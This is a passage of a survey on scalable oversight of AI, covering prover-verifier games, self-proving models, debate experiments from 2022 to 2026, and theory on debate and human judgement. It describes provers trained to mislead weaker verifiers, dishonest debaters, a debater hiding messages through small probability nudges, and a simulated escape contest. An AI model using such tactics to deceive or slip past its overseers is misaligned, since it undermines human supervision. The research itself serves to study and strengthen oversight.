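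Their own game differs in that the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and the penalties depend on the worst case instead of the average. A verifier that is always fooled by one false claim in a thousand may have excellent average accuracy, but it is not sound. Under the new penalties, Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the players have a valid interactive proof exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The result applies to any problem that has a valid proof system. In principle, one prover is enough for PSPACE and two that cannot communicate are enough for NEXP, as in the classical theorems.

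The theorem keeps the classical definition of soundness but does not show how to achieve it. Training uses a limited number of examples, so it cannot measure the worst case directly, and there is rarely any assurance that large networks have reached an equilibrium.

A small experiment shows why the verifier's questions matter. The verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same pattern of links. It could pick a point at random in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. With several rounds of questions, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. In the single-message game, the verifier could not ask questions, and its accuracy did not improve. Debate and the two-prover game did not help either, probably because this simple strategy is harder to learn with more players.

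Hammond and Adam-Day then trained GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The multi-round games with one and two provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate the worst case, they ran each test item ten times and counted the items the verifier got wrong every time. The two-prover game did best on this measure.

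Part of the gain in accuracy came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier initially rejected too many programs, and training made this worse because it kept only the examples that the verifier had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers, it became much more accurate. Ten runs against one trained prover are also far from proof of soundness against every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method in its current form does not guarantee safety, and that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

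### A fixed verifier and a model that learns to prove

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) kept soundness in full by training only the prover. People write the verifier as a program and prove that it rejects false answers from any prover, whatever its computing power. Amit and colleagues call a prover that can usually convince such a verifier a self-proving model.

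Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 30 and 42 it is 6. To prove this, the model supplies two more numbers, 3 and −2, and the verifier makes two checks:

- 6 divides both 30 and 42.
- 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model claimed 12, the first check would fail. If it claimed 3, no pair of whole numbers could pass the second check, since every combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. The verifier therefore always rejects a wrong answer, without having to find the right one.

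The guarantee for the model is weaker than completeness because a trained model will sometimes fail to prove a true claim. Amit and colleagues instead measure how often the model gives an answer and proves it, averaged over a range of questions.

A small model with 6.3 million parameters was trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using three methods. In the first, the model imitated examples of accepted proofs. The second added reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. The third used only imitation, but the examples included intermediate steps of the calculation.

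| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on accepted proofs alone was right 98.8% of the time but failed to prove more than a third of its answers. These failures are inconvenient but not dangerous, because the user can see which answers have no proof. If a model is 99.8% accurate but gives no proofs, the user cannot tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. Learning to prove lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, though the problem is far simpler than the word problems in OpenAI's experiment.

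Full soundness requires someone to supply a sound verifier for each task. Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. Their theory covers any problem in PSPACE, but not questions that depend on human judgement.

They describe RLVR, now a widely used training method, as an implementation of their reinforcement learning approach. The reward works in much the same way, but RLVR lacks much of the guarantee. A program that runs a few tests can accept faulty code. Comparing an output with a known answer can be completely reliable for checking the final result, but it works only for questions that someone has already answered, so a user with a new question receives no proof. OpenAI's correctness-only model shows that this kind of reward can also make the written reasoning harder to check.

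### Harder questions, without the training

Kim and Lee's study nearly replicates OpenAI's training, using the same kind of school problems but older, smaller models. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested more capable models on much harder questions, without training them. They prompted one model to give an answer with three to five supporting claims. A second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest claim, for up to twelve turns in most tests. They wanted to find out which answers a user could rely on.

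In a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers without the prover changing them. Of these, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points higher than the rate for the remaining answers. With GPT-5.4 as the prover and GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier, the verifier accepted only 43% this way, but 97.6% of those were correct.

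The results were worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions. With weaker pairs of models, the accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than the rejected ones, or even less so. Breaking an answer into smaller claims helps only if the verifier can assess them, and Sedoc and colleagues attribute these results to verifiers that did not know enough about the subject to do so.

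More rounds of checking would not necessarily help a human verifier. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check gives the verifier another chance to catch a false claim, but also to reject a true one by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and a true claim must pass twenty checks, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting it falls to about 36%, even when the model answers every question well.

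In most of the dialogues, the prover was trying to give the correct answer. In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. This is encouraging, but a model that has only been told to deceive is a much weaker opponent than one that has been trained against the verifier. In OpenAI's experiment, the sneaky prover easily found solutions that fooled the verifier at first, and began to struggle only after the verifier had been trained on such solutions for several rounds.

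## Does watching a debate help a judge? Experiments from 2022 to 2026

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tested dialogues with one prover and no opponent. Other researchers have measured the effect of adding an opponent, mostly in inference-only experiments, in which models or people argue, a judge gives a verdict, and no model learns from the verdict. These experiments can test four of the five predictions drawn from the 2018 proposal, those about unaided judging, honesty, extra rounds and stronger debaters. Only training runs can test the fifth prediction, that training to win makes answers truer.

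### Stories the judge had not read

The early experiments used questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset on which Guan and Hou later trained their models. For each question, the researchers kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of the two answers, quoting up to three short passages. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question, with the whole story on screen. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had considered it the most plausible mistake. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added, but adding the arguments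 as well did not help further (71.7%).

The writers had argued without answering each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. Its 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

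In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the entire story from the judge. Two people who had read it argued live and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

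For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, assigned at random and wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself.

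Stronger models changed the result within months. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument, and a selector picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, and the judge again saw only the arguments and verified quotations.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
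| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. These results were the clearest support so far for the prediction that debate beats unaided judging, although the unaided judges had almost no information to judge from.

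### What hidden text and forced lies do to the comparison

Debate can easily help when the debaters have information the judge lacks. A judge who has not read a story will do better after seeing the relevant lines, whoever picks them. In the 2022 experiments, quotations were already useful without any argument. Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified quotations, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different plot.

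The amount of evidence does not explain the whole gain. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, and consultancies lasted longer, but judges were right less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent would have had a reason to quote. This shows that opponents are good at finding evidence, but not that they help judges check reasoning that is too hard for them.

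Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant's side is assigned at random. Suppose a model picks the right answer 84% of the time and the judge believes whatever it argues. The judge will be right 84% of the time if the model chooses its own side, but only 50% of the time if a coin toss chooses it, even though the model knows as much and the judge is as gullible in both cases.

Michael and colleagues chose this baseline to represent the worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model has learned to exploit that. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also judging a consultancy. But a chatbot is usually right more than half the time, so a gain over forced consultancy overstates what debate would add in ordinary use.

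*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind. It covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged. Only three of the tasks hid a text from the judge.

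Debate gave more accurate verdicts than forced consultancy across the tasks, but had mixed results compared with a judge answering alone. On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though they all did better still when they could read the text. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training favoured answering questions directly, and that practice at judging debates might help.

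They also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the matching form of debate, a second model argued against the chosen answer. Judges then caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, and on hidden-text tasks their overall accuracy was lower than in open consultancy. Debate may still provide better training rewards, because a model rewarded for confident mistakes learns to repeat them.

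### Rounds, skill and honesty

Experiments have given almost no support to the prediction that more rounds help. Rebuttals did not help the judges in the second QuALITY experiment, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to accuracy either.

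In these experiments, the judges read the whole transcript, and nothing forced the debaters to narrow their disagreement. In theory, extra rounds help because they narrow it. In the debate about primes, for example, each round halved the dispute until the judge had to test only one number. The results therefore show that additional argument rarely changes a verdict, but leave open whether a stricter format would do better.

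Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models and several ways of selecting or revising arguments. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often the judge chose its side. The judge was more accurate when two copies of a higher-rated debater argued against each other, but less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive. In the earlier comparison between people and GPT-4, the more skilled human experts had likewise raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy.

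The effect was much weaker in the DeepMind experiment. On hidden-text tasks, judges reached slightly more accurate verdicts when the debaters were stronger, but this pattern was weaker on other tasks. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating without clearly improving the verdicts. This is mildly discouraging for training, because selecting persuasive arguments is a simple way to approximate what training would do.

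Both teams found that debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, as the 2018 proposal predicted. But the models' training had encouraged honesty, so they may have been poor liars. Michael and colleagues saw evidence of this in consultancy, where dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time and a dishonest GPT-4 only 13%.

A model assigned the wrong answer may also believe it, and so not be lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore asked four models for their own views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before the debates. The models won more often when they defended what they believed. Yet when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated arguments against a debater's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment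 could not measure whether debate led the judge to the truth.

Carro and colleagues also found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns. Such sensitivity to speaking order is a reason to distrust the verdicts, according to the test suggested in 2018. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had this advantage.

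Judges might start with strong opinions about disputed factual claims, which they rarely do with fictional stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges were right about such claims 70.1% of the time after a debate.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) removed both the hidden text and the forced lies. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

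The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact answer showed whether each solution was right.

The main measure was macro-F1. The F1 score for "correct" is high only if most of the solutions the judge accepts are right and the judge accepts most of the right ones. Macro-F1 averages this with the corresponding score for "incorrect". On the puzzles, a judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it would catch no mistakes.

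| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The gains in the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data make a real gain above about three to five points unlikely. In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, these mistakes fell from 18.3% of all cases to 8.3%. Rejections of correct solutions did not increase.

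One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. For three nodes the total is at least 5, but the proposer's program also accepted requests for 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. After the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge made up a new test, saw the program fail and rejected it.

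Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. A judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as one who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairings the two verdicts agreed 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique gives most of the benefit with less computation. They note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

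The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. For the larger Qwen debaters, Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt that didn't tell the judge to distrust the proposer.

| Judge | Gain with original prompt | Gain with simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Scores after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 across the four versions. The gain shrank because judges' scores in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing, so they report gains of 7 to 16 points across the three successful pairings.

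### Why being good at checking was not enough

Supporters of debate often argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Elasky and colleagues measured this difference, known as the generator-verifier gap, by comparing how often each debater model solved a problem with how often it correctly judged a solution. Every debater was better at judging than at solving, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

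The gap did not predict success because it compares the critic only with itself, and the judge also has the easier task of checking a finished solution. A critic can raise the judge's accuracy only if it knows something about the solution that the judge would miss. The table combines the published solve rates with each model's share of correct verdicts, calculated from the error rates.

| Debaters and judge | Debater solves the problem | Critic judges the solution correctly | Judge alone judges it correctly |
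|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 90.9% | 75.8% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 78.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 89.4% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 76.4% | 74.9% |

The gpt-oss critic was much better at judging solutions than at producing them, but the judge working alone was slightly better than the critic at judging them. In the three successful pairings, the critic outscored the judge by 11 to 15 percentage points.

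Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts for this checking. Among the correct verdicts in the sample, judges in the successful pairings had done some checking of their own in at least 91% of full debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge invented a line of code that handled zero, dismissed the warning and approved the program with 99% confidence.

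Both parts of this condition held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues therefore present the condition as a hypothesis. Its first part is easy to test before using debate if some problems with known answers are available.

### What the June 2026 update changed

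In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Debate now improved on consultancy in five of eight pairings. The larger Qwen pairing gained on mathematics, as it had on code, and the smaller one again showed no clear improvement. But gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code, gained 6.4 points of macro-F1 on mathematics.

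The update puts more weight on the judge's ability. According to the update, debate helps once the judge is capable enough to engage with the critic's reasoning, and that threshold varies by subject. gpt-oss-20B falls below it on code and above it on mathematics, so users would have to find the threshold separately for each kind of task.

The gain for gpt-oss on mathematics is also less impressive than it looks. Its judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer. The proposer's speeches had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about the answer-only level. Full debate clearly beat judging from the answer alone in four of the eight pairings, by about 5 to 19 points. This comparison is the closest to the 2018 prediction about unaided judging.

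New figures also weaken the claim that judges check what the critic says. The larger Qwen judge's recall on code, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues now think that much of the benefit comes from a better-informed critic and a judge that largely accepts its view without checking. Such a judge would offer little protection against a critic trying to mislead it.

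In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, and that the method is closer to an elaborate grading procedure. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial and plan to train models in both forms. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether honest argument beats dishonest argument. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by penalising judges who agree too readily. Elasky and colleagues responded by publishing plain accuracies, which show smaller but still significant gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five pairings.

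The results also depend on reliable answer keys. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges far more likely to approve wrong solutions. The group traced this to errors in the benchmark and found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One test expected nine dates from 1 to 10 January, although the instructions said to include both ends. In May, Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because a correct final answer can hide faulty reasoning. The June results on mathematics still use final answers, so they deserve less weight than those on code and puzzles.

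### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

A central question for supervision is how quickly accuracy falls as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for four contests between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it: debate, a social deduction game, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated escape attempt. For each contest, they plotted the players' Elo ratings against a general rating of the models' ability.

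In debates over common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, but the debaters' ability made almost no difference. Engels and colleagues attribute this to the two debaters pulling the judge in opposite directions. They find the result encouraging because stronger debaters did not overwhelm the judge. However, stronger debaters also did not make the verdicts more accurate, contrary to the 2018 prediction.

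They then used the fitted lines to estimate the chance that a trusted model could successfully supervise one rated 400 points higher. In chess, the weaker player would expect to score about one point in eleven games at that gap. The supervision could pass through intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, but every step had to succeed. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other contests.

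Debate looks far better on these figures, but a judge guessing between two answers would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other contests. The estimate therefore gives debate almost no advantage over guessing at this gap. But the estimate is an extrapolation, and nobody ran the chain of supervision it describes.

A model's general rating may also be a poor guide to how well it can judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it judged about 92% of the solutions correctly after watching Gemini 3.1 Pro debate. In those puzzles, a critic could point to a specific square in a grid, and the judge could check it against the examples.

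## Theorems rewritten for human judgement, 2023 to 2026

In the ARC-AGI-2 debates, a critic could reduce the judge's task from checking a whole solution to checking one square. Since 2023, theorists have tried to work out when a long task that depends on human judgement can be reduced in this way, and how many judgements the check would take. The strongest classical theorems do not settle this, because they fail when a computation includes questions to a person.

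### What an oracle breaks

Suppose a prover claims that 700 of the 1,000 clauses in a contract are fair to the tenant. At the end of the sum-check protocol, a person would have to judge a random point that corresponds to no clause. The protocol works only if all the answers fit one low-degree polynomial, so inventing them would not help.

Two debaters can settle the same claim without polynomials by repeatedly halving the contract, as in the count of primes, until a person has to read only one clause. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE still holds when an oracle is added for a similar reason, since its proof treats the judge's final check as the end of a game and doesn't depend on how the check works. With an oracle, reaching the larger classes also requires opponents.

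| Class | Enough without an oracle | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two opposed debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two opposed debaters who can cross-examine separate copies of each other |
| RE | Two provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles | Two opposed debaters who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

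RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers some program will eventually confirm, however long it takes. The last row is only of theoretical interest, since no real model has unlimited memory. In every row, the debate version assumes that both debaters play optimally, whereas the classical guarantees hold however the provers behave.

Chen and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule does not apply where a program can check the answer, as in the greatest-common-divisor example, and a protocol that relativises may still fail for other reasons.

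A lone prover cannot pass it for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose the question is whether the number of fair clauses is even. A prover can reverse the answer by lying about one clause. A verifier who has a person read ten clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the lie, but an opponent could tell the verifier which clause to check.

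### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem let the honest debater do unlimited work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. The verifier is a simple program that occasionally asks a person a question.

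Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language, and some steps, such as excluding clearly flawed studies, call for judgement. In a small version, studies A and B found a benefit and C and D found none. The plan is to keep the sound studies and answer "yes" if more than half of them found a benefit. People would consider all four sound, so the right answer is "no". Alice wants the answer to be "yes" and writes this trace.

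| Line | Alice's entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study A is sound: yes | Ask a person |
| 2 | Study B is sound: yes | Ask a person |
| 3 | Study C is sound: yes | Ask a person |
| 4 | Study D is sound: no | Ask a person |
| 5 | Studies kept: 3 | Lines 1 to 4 |
| 6 | Kept studies that found a benefit: 2 | Lines 1 to 4 and the published results |
| 7 | More than half found a benefit: yes | Lines 5 and 6 |

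Bob carries out the same plan, compares his trace with Alice's and names line 4. The verifier asks a person whether study D is sound, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth about study D, she would have needed a false entry further down, such as one stating that four studies were kept, two found a benefit, and two is more than half of four. Bob would then name line 7, and the verifier would reject it without asking anyone.

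If the conclusion is false, at least one line must be false, and the verifier checks only the line Bob names. A trace of a million lines would therefore need at most one human judgement. Obfuscated arguments cannot arise here because the plan determines what every line should contain, so Bob can find the error by doing the work himself.

This requires debaters who can predict what people would say. In training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the models rely on what they already know about human judgement, and would use human raters only to answer the verifier's questions. After training, they would use no raters, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

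Alice, rather than the researcher, may propose the plan and argue for it step by step, provided people could check the whole argument given enough time. The protocol does not help with conclusions that a model reaches in ways nobody could write out and check.

### When people disagree

Real raters may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the trace has to include chance outcomes. In the 2018 protocol, a dishonest debater could rig these outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having the debaters draw them together.

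1. Alice states how likely a rater is to call study D flawed, say 75%.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the trace records the study as flawed. Otherwise it records the study as sound.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any line and dispute Alice's probability. The verifier then puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her figure.

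The result in step 2 is random as long as at least one debater picks randomly, so a dishonest debater cannot steer it. The verifier accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time if Alice is honest, and a false claim at most 40% of the time if Bob is honest. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these rates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

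The theorem requires that small changes in people's answers not change the conclusion too much. A plan is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every human answer by up to some amount shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 favourable judgements. If each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion holds about 90% of the time, but if each has a 99.8% chance, it holds only 82% of the time. A shift of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement lowers the conclusion's probability by almost 9 percentage points, so K is at least 86.

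The number of human answers the verifier needs grows with the square of K, but not with the length of the plan. In complexity theory, this counts as constant if K is fixed. But with the published protocol's figures and K equal to 1, the verifier would collect about 20 million answers about the disputed line to test whether Alice's probability was right to within a sixth of a percentage point. Researchers usually don't try to keep such figures small in proofs like this, but even a much leaner version would need far too many answers for a single training label.

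Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem also defines the correct answers as the ones people give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when raters are wrong about some questions.

The tolerance for noisy answers creates another gap. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can win with acceptable probabilities while using them to convey something else. Always nudging the figures slightly upwards could signal one message, and always nudging them downwards another. Each nudge is too small for Bob to win a dispute over it, but the information adds up over the rounds. The paper proposes looking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which takes more work from the verifier. This reduces how much a debater can convey but doesn't prevent it entirely, and other choices, such as which true facts to mention first, could still influence what the verifier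 believes.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict every time. The length of the debate does not count toward this measure.

The judge needs to read only a few bits if the computation can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, that number takes ten bits. The judge reads it, then checks the gate's output against its two inputs, which adds three bits for a total of 13. In general, the number of bits the judge reads is the logarithm (base 2) of the number of gates, plus three.

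The same trick works on the long calculation a judge may need to decide who won an ordinary debate. Alice can write out that calculation, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The main theorem follows: for an input of n bits, the problems a judge can decide by reading some fixed multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a modest amount of extra advice for each input length. The judge cannot read far fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions, and if a problem depends on all n bits, every one of them must be reachable.

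The paper's figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit. The theorem guarantees only that some multiple of 20 queries is enough. If the judge's calculation took a trillion gates, the bound would be 43 queries, which is still very few.

Counting bits is a poor measure of human effort. Someone might need an hour to decide whether study D is sound, but the answer counts as one bit. The theorem also excludes questions about human values, because it assumes a fixed function that everyone knows. It gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so it has the same gap that obfuscated arguments exposed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both limits as open problems, along with whether debates between real language models would show the same savings.

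### One prover and a tolerant computation

Chen and colleagues object to debate's assumptions that the two models are equally capable, that they have good reason to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. In July 2026 they proposed single-prover protocols for two kinds of computation that the impossibility proof does not cover.

The first kind is robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the simplest version, the prover runs the whole computation and commits to a list of every question it asked the oracle and every answer. The commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, so the prover cannot change the list later. It then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. Classical methods work for this step because the answers are now fixed data and the proof needs no oracle. Finally, the verifier picks entries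 at random and asks the oracle those questions itself.

Suppose the result stays correct when up to 5% of the answers are wrong. It can then be false only if more than 5% of the list is false, and 40 random checks will miss every false entry less than 13% of the time. This holds whether the computation used a thousand judgements or a million, and repetition reduces the risk further. The cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is safe against any prover, but it needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

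The second kind of computation uses an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial. The prover combines all its questions into one polynomial and all the answers into another. The verifier obtains the values of both at a random point and asks the oracle a single question, the value of the first polynomial. If any of the prover's answers was false, the oracle's answer will almost certainly differ from the value of the second. This brings back the requirement that ruled out sum-check, because the oracle has to answer at points that correspond to no real question. People cannot do this, though a database can if it is converted into a polynomial. Even then, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy would have to process the whole database.

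### Which tasks are tolerant enough

Robustness is the more promising condition for human judgement. Like stability in prover-estimator debate, it is more likely to hold when a conclusion rests on many comparable pieces of evidence, for example when someone estimates whether most complaints to a company are about late deliveries.

The legal contract that Chen and colleagues use to introduce the problem is not robust, because one bad clause can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same example in 2023 and pointed out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

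Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust, but this helps less than it seems to. If five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, there are 5,000 answers, but changing three can reverse the verdict on one clause and with it the conclusion. The result can therefore withstand less than 0.06% wrong answers, and the verifier would need more than 3,000 checks. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question which realistic tasks are robust. They also assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation, which excludes tasks that nobody knows how to do.

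*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related condition in a debate between two models, Alice and Bob. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, and she loses at once, or pick a subclaim for the next round. Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a false one. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob can reject her argument as too fragile.

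Bob therefore doesn't have to know where the mistake is. After five such rounds, his chance of ending at a false subclaim is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions will almost certainly expose the lie. Checking every subclaim would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

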